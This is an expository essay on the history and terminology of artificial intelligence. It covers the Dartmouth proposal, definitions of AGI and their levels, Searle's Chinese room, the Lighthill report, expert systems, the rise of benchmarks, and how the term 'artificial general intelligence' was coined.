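# Incremental and revolutionary approaches to artificial intelligence, and the aim of building artificial general intelligence

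## The two approaches and the terms used for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) research began with the aim of reproducing every feature of intelligence in a machine. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months on the subject at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought one summer could bring a significant advance on at least one of these. They also divided the work into seven problem areas, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement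 and the role of randomness in creative thought, and a researcher could study most of these without working on the others.

Over the following decades, most of the field moved from the general problem to the separate ones. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995) described a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which are competent in one area of expertise. In *Routes to the Summit*, he compared human-level AI to an unclimbed peak. The early climbs went well, but only on easy ground. Some climbers then gave up the summit and said it was nobler and more important to help people along the route. Others decided that none of the known routes led to the top and looked for a different one. Meanwhile, the climbing gear had become so useful that still more people left for "green valleys" in biology, business and defence. A minority continued to pursue human-level AI, and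 in the early 2000s some of them began to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Most AI researchers take the incremental approach, in which they improve performance on specified tasks step by step and judge their work by those tasks. They usually compare systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Researchers who take the revolutionary approach aim directly at general intelligence and usually expect to need a new design to reach it.

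### Aim, method and pace

The labels "incremental" and "revolutionary" combine three separate questions about aim, method and pace. The aim may be a system for specific tasks or one with general ability. The method may be to improve a known technique or to find a new design. Progress may come steadily or in sudden jumps. Plenty of research fits neither stereotype, in which the incrementalist wants better results on a task, from familiar techniques, at a steady rate, and the revolutionary wants general intelligence, from a new design, after a breakthrough.

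OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the clearest case of a revolutionary aim pursued by mostly incremental methods. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so its aim is general. Its main products are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then usually train these models further to follow instructions and solve problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recounts in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that around 2017 the company turned to a small number of research directions that keep improving with more computing power, a strategy researchers call scaling. OpenAI's staff also found new algorithms, but Pachocki regards them largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling.

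Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI at Meta, also aims to build artificial general intelligence, but he regards the language-model route as essentially a dead end (Brown University, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, wants to build "universally intelligent systems centered on world models", according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*. A world model predicts the state of the world after an action, which allows a system to plan. LeCun wants such models to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data as well as text (Brown University, 2026).

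A new design can also come from people working on a specific task. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation. Companies that wanted to build AGI later adopted it.

Pace is a different kind of matter, because it is a fact about the world that researchers can only guess at. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, but now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. This reversed its view of how to act safely, though its aim stayed the same. If progress is sudden, a developer should treat present systems with exaggerated caution, as practice for a later, decisive system. OpenAI did this when it at first held back its GPT-2 model. If progress is continuous, releasing the current system teaches a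 developer how to make the next one safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by "continuous".

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists method and pace as separate assumptions. One assumption is that frontier systems will stay within the current paradigm. Another is "approximate continuity", which means that capability will not jump sharply as long as the inputs of computation and research effort are continuous. Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be very fast if those inputs grow quickly.

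In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. The efficiency gains come largely from many small changes, and only partly from breakthroughs like the transformer. Together, the three rates multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten, or a thousandfold in three years. How much this increases ability is uncertain, and they allow for anything from linear to exponential growth. But a researcher who makes only small improvements may still live through an abrupt change. Pachocki thinks that if development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems doing more and more of the work on their successors.

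### Breadth and level of ability

A narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks and is competent only at those. AGI has roughly the breadth of human ability, including at tasks it wasn't built for. Human-level AI is the older name for the same aim, and it defines the level of ability by comparison with people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. None of these terms is defined by usefulness or profit. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which can generate billions in economic value without being generally intelligent.

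Writers often place the terms on a single scale. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, distinguishes narrow, general and super as three levels of capability. This scale mixes two measures, because a system moves from narrow to general by gaining breadth and from general to super by gaining skill. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, does that one job better than the world's top scientists, so it is superhuman but still ranks at the lowest level. A machine that could attempt everything a person can, but did most of it badly, would have no obvious place on the scale.

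Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, use a grid instead. Its columns are breadth, either narrow or general. Its rows are level:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

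Percentiles are based only on people who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the machine with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

A system can have much breadth and a low level of performance, or the reverse, but measuring breadth requires choosing a level first. Suppose B(p) is the share of a long list of tasks on which a system does at least as well as a fraction p of skilled adults. B(p) never increases as p rises. For a strong chess engine, it is tiny and flat, because the engine does only one task but does it well enough to count at every level. For a system that is mediocre at many tasks, B(p) starts high and drops fast. A "Competent AGI" is a system for which B(0.5) is high. Morris and colleagues hesitate to say how high. They expect a very large share but probably less than all, because individual people are also generally intelligent without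 being good at everything.

The two columns are the weakest part of the grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality on five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels depend on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters, whereas Morris and colleagues grade systems by minimum performance across tasks.

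Definitions of AGI also differ in which humans they compare the machine with. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the median human on most cognitive tasks and equate this with "Competent AGI", although that level is set at the median skilled adult. The median human cannot program or read Portuguese, so a machine with neither ability could match that person on those tasks, but it would fall short of the median adult who has the skill. The definitions of superintelligence differ more. Morris and colleagues require it to outperform every individual person across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

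### Strong and weak AI

Many people use "strong AI" to mean a high position on this grid, but the philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains human understanding. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example by making hypotheses more rigorous. Searle did not object to weak AI, but set out to refute strong AI.

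The argument rests on a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching incoming symbols to outgoing ones by shape alone. To people outside, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives one of the key claims as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics"; that is, rules about the shapes of symbols do not supply their meanings.

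Critics answered with what Searle calls the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Searle responded by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still knows no Chinese. A critic can insist that the memorised program forms a second subsystem in the man that understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only reason to believe that such a subsystem exists is that the answers are correct.

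Whether or not Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, it has no bearing on what machines can do. Searle assumes from the start that the room performs perfectly, so the argument could not show that AGI is impossible, and a working AGI would not refute it. The argument also does not depend on how broad a program's abilities are. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a customer who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program was narrow, so people who said it literally understood the stories were making a strong-AI claim about narrow AI.

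The meaning of "strong AI" nevertheless changed. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using the term for machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. The change is understandable, because "strong" suggests power and Searle's "weak AI", the computer as a tool, is close to the idea of software tools for single jobs. Many people probably also assume that a machine able to do everything a person does would have a mind, so both senses would apply to the same machines. Searle denied that assumption. Morris and colleagues leave minds out of their definition of AGI because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious.

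### Four systems as tests of the terms

| System | Breadth | Level | Place on the grid of Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Faster and more accurate than any person | "No AI" |
| Deep Blue | Chess | Beat the world champion | Virtuoso, narrow |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | Better than any person | Superhuman, narrow |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | Most tasks in text | Unskilled human on most tasks, higher on some | Emerging AGI |

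Judged only by breadth and level, a pocket calculator is a superhuman narrow system, like AlphaFold. Morris and colleagues instead put calculator software in an extra row at the bottom of their table, below all AI. This seems to conflict with their first principle, which is to judge a system by its capabilities and ignore the process behind them, because a calculator outperforms people by as much as any system in the table. They probably excluded it because programmers wrote its whole procedure in advance, but programmers did much the same for Deep Blue, which the table counts as AI. Breadth and level can therefore rank AI systems, but they do not settle which systems are AI. Searle would not have worried about this boundary, since on his account programmed computers, like adding machines, understand nothing.

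According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the company's chess computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, started from the rules of chess, shogi or Go and became superhuman by playing against itself. Whether AlphaZero was more general than Deep Blue depends on whether the name refers to the learning procedure or to the networks it produced. The procedure worked for all three games, but each network could play only one, just as Deep Blue could.

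*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether they describe AI that can learn to do tasks or AI that can already do them. Judged by what it can learn, AlphaZero is broader than Deep Blue, though board games are a small part of what people can learn. A grid with only two columns cannot show such differences in breadth.

Researchers disagree about whether the early language models were broad enough to count as general. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depend on getting facts right. They therefore classed these models as general AI, at the lowest level. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, most experts still count ChatGPT as narrow,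 alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. That is hard to reconcile with the same work's definition of narrow AI as a system with a single function. It makes more sense on the ladder, where any system below human level belongs on the bottom rung. The models have since improved a great deal. Genewein and colleagues describe those of 2026 as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

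## How specific tasks became the measure of AI research

For about thirty years after the Dartmouth workshop, AI researchers had no agreed way to tell whether they were making progress. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call the field in this period a "protoscience". Some researchers wanted programs that reason by formal logic, some wanted to imitate human thought, and others built networks modelled on the brain. No experiment could decide between these approaches. Computers were too weak for realistic problems, so each camp demonstrated its methods on puzzles, simplified chess and imaginary worlds of coloured blocks.

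Because they had so little to show, researchers used predictions to attract money and attention. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, suggested in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1966, Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

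American researchers could survive such failures because their main patron, the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), asked for little in return. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programme, believed in funding people and letting them choose their projects. According to Koch and Peterson, ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for decades afterwards the leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received two or three million dollars a year. In the early 1970s, under pressure over broken promises, researchers had to describe their projects' military relevance. At first this changed the paperwork more than the research. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford recalled that he and his colleagues knew almost nothing about the military, and that agency staff ended up writing the justifications.

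### The Lighthill report

British researchers had no such protection. The Science Research Council (SRC), which funded most university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI work. Bushell (2025) explains in *Brain boxes* that it also worried the field wasn't delivering what it had promised. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. The SRC asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the SRC published his survey in 1973.

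Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the research into three categories according to its long-term purpose:

- **Category A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading typed characters, translating documents or assembling products.
- **Category C, study of the central nervous system:** computer models of the brain and mind that scientists can compare with data from neurobiology and psychology.
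- **Category B, the "bridge", or building robots:** devices and programs that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job. A program that plays chess or stacks imaginary blocks counts as a robot in this sense.

Lighthill approved of automation and nervous-system research because each had a clear aim and a related, established field whose specialists could judge the work. Engineers could compare a new device with what ordinary engineering achieved. His example was an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control technology, whose failure rate had to be below one in ten million landings. Psychologists could check a model of memory against their experiments. He still found much of this work disappointing, especially on speech recognition and translation, but it had some solid achievements.

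Robot building had no comparable test. Its supporters justified it by what it might contribute to automation and to the study of the brain, but Lighthill thought it had contributed little. It was also the only link between those two subjects, so when he judged that it had failed, he doubted that AI was a single field.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A general problem-solving program has to search through combinations of facts and possible actions, and the number of combinations grows explosively with the size of the problem. If a program has 30 options at every step, it must examine 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences to look four steps ahead, and about 590 trillion to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only two steps further in the same time, because two more steps multiply the work by 900. He concluded that faster computers would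 not solve this problem for general programs.

Human knowledge of the problem did help, since programs could use it to rule out options. DENDRAL, a program that infers a molecule's structure from mass spectrometer readings, worked well because its makers had studied in detail how chemical structures affect those readings. Chess programs had reached the level of a good English club player, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written the formulas for evaluating positions. But knowledge of molecules is no use in chess, so he expected programs to succeed to the extent that they were specialised, and he thought a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

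Lighthill considered one possible counterexample, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that held a conversation in English about blocks on a table. He admired it, but pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks, and that a wider subject would run into the combinatorial explosion again. He expected AI to break up over the next 25 years, with each part joining the field that used it.

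This was largely right as a forecast of the 1990s, but Lighthill underestimated learning. He thought machine recognition of handwritten characters was completely out of reach. By 1996 commercial cheque readers were using neural networks from Bell Labs to recognise handwritten digits, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. The combinatorial explosion defeats a program that searches blindly, and programmers can write down only a limited amount of knowledge by hand. A program can avoid part of both problems by learning from examples which possibilities to ignore.

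In his 1974 review of Lighthill's survey, John McCarthy objected that its three categories left no place for studying the structure of information and of problem solving independently of applications and of how animals do it, which he thought was, or should be, the main work of AI. He thought that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If there is such a subject, then chess programs are experiments in it, much like work on fruit flies in genetics, and it doesn't matter that they neither do a useful job nor model the brain. Lighthill had left this subject out of his classification and judged the work by other aims, which he found it served poorly.

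McCarthy also answered the technical argument. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, he wrote, and a heuristic was a device for reducing it. They put knowledge in by hand because nobody yet knew how to represent knowledge of the world in a program, and most of them thought they had to solve that problem before a machine could acquire knowledge by itself. The landing system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, he added, and a plane that had to find and land on a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

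This is a good reply to the classification, but it deals less well with the record of general-purpose programs. Those programs had also failed by their inventors' own standards. McCarthy admitted this, saying that some of the inventors had published predictions with dates and had been mistaken.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traces Lighthill's verdict to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise by sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Given that principle, he already had a strong reason to be suspicious of robot building, which had no outside user. Agar also found that the SRC had steered the supposedly independent report in advance. The classification may not have been Lighthill's own. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh and attacked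 the report for years, had earlier drawn the field for the SRC as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bridge between them.

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to Bushell. But Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, agreed with Lighthill that AI was mainly a tool for understanding the mind, and in his response to the report he coined the name "cognitive science" for that work.

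### Expert systems

Expert systems followed the specialised approach that Lighthill recommended, and for a while they made a lot of money. An expert system stores facts and if-then rules that programmers have collected from human specialists, and draws conclusions by chaining the rules together. Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, had worked on DENDRAL. They did well at jobs like interpreting mass spectra or working out which loans a bank customer could have, where a limited set of facts is enough to determine the answer.

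Expert systems ran into trouble when companies sold them for wider problems such as medical diagnosis. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule connecting those diseases with the patient's sex. A doctor would not need such a rule. To extend an expert system's scope, people had to think of more of these rules and write them by hand. Koch and Peterson recount that by 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank were warning the public that the technology was old and its intelligence limited.

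The market collapsed in the late 1980s. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Companies kept using rule-based programs but called them "business logic". Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, said that nobody talked about reproducing all of human intelligence any more and described "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Some researchers complained that the field had abandoned its aim. But specialisation alone didn't give funders a way to judge which of two speech recognition projects was better.

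### The common task method

Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol, and US funders largely stayed away from the subject until the mid-1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA with a small budget, proposed a way to see at once what the money was buying. DARPA called it the Common Task Framework. It works like this:

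1. The organiser chooses a task, such as turning recorded speech into text.
2. Every team gets the same data, with the correct answers, and uses it to build a system.
3. The organiser holds back a separate test set that no team has seen.
4. Each system runs on the test set and receives a single score, such as the percentage of words it gets right.
5. The organiser ranks the systems by score.

In DARPA's version the winner got the grant, and every team had to share its methods.

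The held-out test matters most. A system could memorise the shared data and score perfectly on it without having learned anything that carries over to new recordings. If the test set has n items, the error on it is

error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where f(x) is the system's answer to item x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what makes this number informative. It is enough that the test items are independent of the system, that they are a random sample from one source, and that there are plenty of them. The score then estimates how well the system will do on more items from the same source. Any larger conclusion, for example that the field is getting better at vision in general, needs further evidence.

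Charles Wayne, also at DARPA, organised the first competition in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound or word is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed this kind of model as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. It won decisively in 1988, when five more teams took part.

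The result didn't completely surprise everyone. IBM had worked on statistical speech recognition since the 1970s, and by 1984 it had a system with a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. Fred Jelinek, who ran the group, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. After years of argument, DARPA's competitions compared the two approaches on the same recordings. They also gave DARPA more say over what counted as progress, since it now chose the problems and broke them into tasks. One speech researcher complained that this was like being back in first grade.

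The method soon spread to language processing, document retrieval and computer vision. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that current systems classify with about 99.87% accuracy. Conferences began to run competitions without DARPA, often with company sponsors. Koch and Peterson found that, over time, a record score replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for getting a paper into the leading machine learning conferences, although a record score alone was not enough.

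ImageNet was the most important of these benchmarks. It contained about 1.3 million photographs, and the organisers paid people through an online marketplace to label the objects in them. Researchers competed on it every year from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was close to that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main change was that AlexNet ran on graphics chips, so its makers could give it 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. Within a few years most of the field had moved to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

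### What a ranking rewards

Suppose a benchmark consists of naming the object in each of 1,000 photographs, and the best system so far gets 800 right. One team adjusts that system and adds training data. Another builds a rough first version of a new design that may learn from far fewer examples. A third team has good arguments for a design that nobody has built.

| Entry | Correct out of 1,000 | Rank |
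|---|---|---|
| Adjusted version of the best system | 810 | 1 |
| Best system so far | 800 | 2 |
| First version of a new design | 620 | 3 |
| Design that exists only on paper | no score | none |

The first team has gained one percentage point and holds the record. The ranking measures only present performance, so the new design scores 620 whether it would reach 950 after five years of work or never get past 650. The design that exists only on paper can't enter at all. A researcher who needs a publication this year would be wise to join the first team.

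The one-point gain may also be luck. A score of 80% on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so testing on another 1,000 could plausibly reverse the order of the top two. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites studies in which the winner depended more on the choice of test set than on the method, and others in which changing a model's random starting values made more difference than the reported improvement.

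The new design would do better under other kinds of evaluation. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. A design that learns from few examples would stand out on such a curve, but Koch and Peterson report that tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced learning curves. McCarthy complained about something similar in 1974, after a newsletter printed the results of a computer chess tournament as if the programs were human players. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move.

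### Scientific monoculture

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI into a "monoculture", a field with one main method, one measure of success and a handful of dominant organisations. They interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives, and searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms connected with five approaches to AI. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew exponentially.

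They explain this partly by the incentive in the example above. When a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current record-holder. Money also encouraged this approach, because larger networks needed more data and computing power, and technology companies had both. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

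The counts show that other methods declined, but not that benchmarking was the reason. Under any system of rewards, researchers would probably have moved to a method that worked much better. The timing also suggests that benchmarks alone don't produce a monoculture. They were already central in the 1990s and 2000s, when decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had followers. Koch and Peterson argue that these methods coexisted because they were about equally accurate with the data and computers of the time, and because reviewers still cared about theory and efficiency. Benchmarking seems to have narrowed the field only once one method clearly outperformed the others and kept improving with size.

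*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, also describes a feedback effect. Large neural networks are hard to interpret, so reviewers have fewer ways to judge them other than by their scores, which makes the scores matter even more.

Koch and Peterson also expected the monoculture to spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) offers some support. Since 2015, research using deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in the health, life, physical and social sciences, while older statistical methods such as linear regression have stagnated or grown more slowly than those fields. This is evidence that the technique has spread, but not that biologists and sociologists now also reward each other for record scores.

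Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues extend the argument in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026) to ideas whose value appears only later. Such ideas score badly at first, and benchmarks make it harder for them to survive that period. The LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997 and attracted little notice for about a decade before it powered voice assistants. Neural machine translation also dates from 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many years, partly because they had already been tuned for years and a new system had to match all that tuning to compete.

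One objection is that all of these ideas succeeded in the end. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can identify the ideas that were lost for good, and compare the case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. The comparison supports keeping some variety, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend. One of their own examples also counts against their argument. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks improve by competing with each other, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

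### The case for shared tests

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, call the tables of scores in language research epistemically irrelevant. The speech recognition competitions of 1987 and 1988 are hard to reconcile with this claim. Rule-based and statistical researchers had disagreed for years, and each side could explain away the other's demonstrations. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, programme managers judged the work partly by how nervous the speakers looked before shared tests were introduced. A shared test on unseen recordings then showed that the rule-based approach, though theoretically respectable, performed worse.

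Benchmarks also helped deep learning gain acceptance when it was unpopular. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a test everyone understood changed people's minds. He thinks that without ImageNet, acceptance might have come many years later or not at all. AlexNet offered almost no new theory, so it would have done little to impress reviewers who looked for theoretical novelty. Biologists came to accept AlphaFold in a similar way, after it far outperformed earlier methods in a protein-prediction contest that had been running since 1994.

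In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems admits that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, because people who repeatedly see their scores and adjust their systems end up fitting the test. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet.

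Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture may be bringing the field closer to its original goal of general intelligence, through work on commercial tasks and without a theory of the mind. If they are right, researchers who gave up that goal may have done more to advance it than those who kept it.

Critics and defenders of benchmarks both cite neural networks as evidence. Around 2000, support vector machines scored better than neural networks, but by 2012 the necessary data and chips were available and neural networks did best on ImageNet. Each ranking was probably correct for its time. But neural networks could only succeed in 2012 because some people had kept working on them while other methods scored better. Much of that work took place in psychology and engineering departments, and later in groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano, away from the traditional centres of AI.

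## How artificial general intelligence became a research aim of its own

By the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked on specialised tasks. Nils Nilsson, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had worked on AI since its early years, still wanted machines with general intelligence. Each had his own idea of what was missing.

### What the pioneers thought was missing

When Nilsson published *Eye on the Prize* in 1995, he was optimistic that the field would soon return to building programs with general, humanlike competence. These programs would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do, rather than make them obsolete. He recalls in his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), that he called such systems "habile". A habile program would have to work out when to consult a chess engine or a medical expert system, and what to do with the answer.

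In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* (2005), Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the work people do for pay. In a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he showed a sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including roofer's helper, paralegal, small engine repairer and marriage counsellor. He wanted engineers to build one general-purpose system and teach it these jobs, rather than write a special-purpose program for each. The system would start with "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities", including the ability to improve through learning.

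Teaching the system 1,500 jobs could take as long as programming them unless what it learns in one job helps it with the next. Nilsson also didn't settle which capabilities to build in. A system with too few may never learn anything difficult, and building in too many would amount to writing an expert system by hand.

The idea of a teachable machine was much older. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Minsky wrote in 1961 that such a machine must be able to solve the first problem with the abilities it starts with, and each later problem by combining methods it developed on earlier ones. The only alternatives he saw were to give the machine advanced abilities at the start or to imitate evolution's enormous search. Nilsson thought researchers had tried both alternatives and had produced useful tools but no human-level AI, so he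 wanted them to seriously try teaching a machine through a graded series of problems.

Minsky was harsher in a later interview for the book *Hal's Legacy*, where he complained that nobody had tried to make a thinking machine and that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". He wanted researchers to return to the deepest questions about general intelligence. But he exaggerated in saying that nobody had tried, because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could deal with them. It could solve puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi, but it didn't learn.

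McCarthy's work was largely about common sense. In ordinary logic, a new fact never invalidates an earlier conclusion, but people often draw conclusions that they take back when they learn more. If a robot moves a chair into the next room, for example, a person assumes that the chair keeps its colour and that the walls stay where they are. A program that reasons by ordinary logic needs a way to represent everything that doesn't change, and finding one is called the frame problem. McCarthy hoped to solve it with "nonmonotonic" reasoning, in which a program assumes that an action changes only what its description mentions, and drops the assumption if it turns out to be wrong.

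McCarthy saw two routes to human-level AI. Researchers could simulate how the human intellect works, which would require successes in psychology and neurophysiology, or they could write programs that behave intelligently by whatever means. He expected both to work eventually and described them as in a race.

The return to general intelligence that Nilsson had expected in 1995 was slow to come. In his 2008 lecture, he listed 22 techniques that AI had produced, from neural networks to particle filtering, but said that "little work" was aimed at human-level AI and asked why. He also showed a chart, credited to his colleague Peter Hart, that tracked AI's progress by the age of the person it could imitate. The chart went from a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver by 2005, and placed a ten-year-old child at a future date marked with question marks.

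Money was probably part of the reason. When Nilsson proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors sometimes asked him, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" His answer, that it was supposed to be general purpose, seldom satisfied them.

### The name

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 article *Nanotechnology and International Security*. According to a Stack Exchange answer that quotes him, he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Gubrud was writing about the dangers of future technology, not proposing a research programme, and the phrase didn't catch on.

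The term appeared again, independently, about five years later. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with his colleague Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel admits he didn't love it but thought it better than the alternatives. He learned about Gubrud's article only some years after adopting the term.

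Some of Goertzel's dates are wrong. He says the book came out in 2005, but its copyright date is 2007. The editors say in their preface that it took three years to make, so they may have finished most of it by about 2005, which would explain the mistake. One chapter has a postscript dated July 2002, which fits his memory of when the project began. He also puts the second AGI conference in 2010, but it took place in 2009.

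Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to "strong AI", which Ray Kurzweil was using to mean much the same thing as artificial general intelligence. Its opposite, "weak AI", was a rude name for a program like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense. (Goertzel describes strong AI as Searle's own hypothesis, which is slightly wrong.) "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

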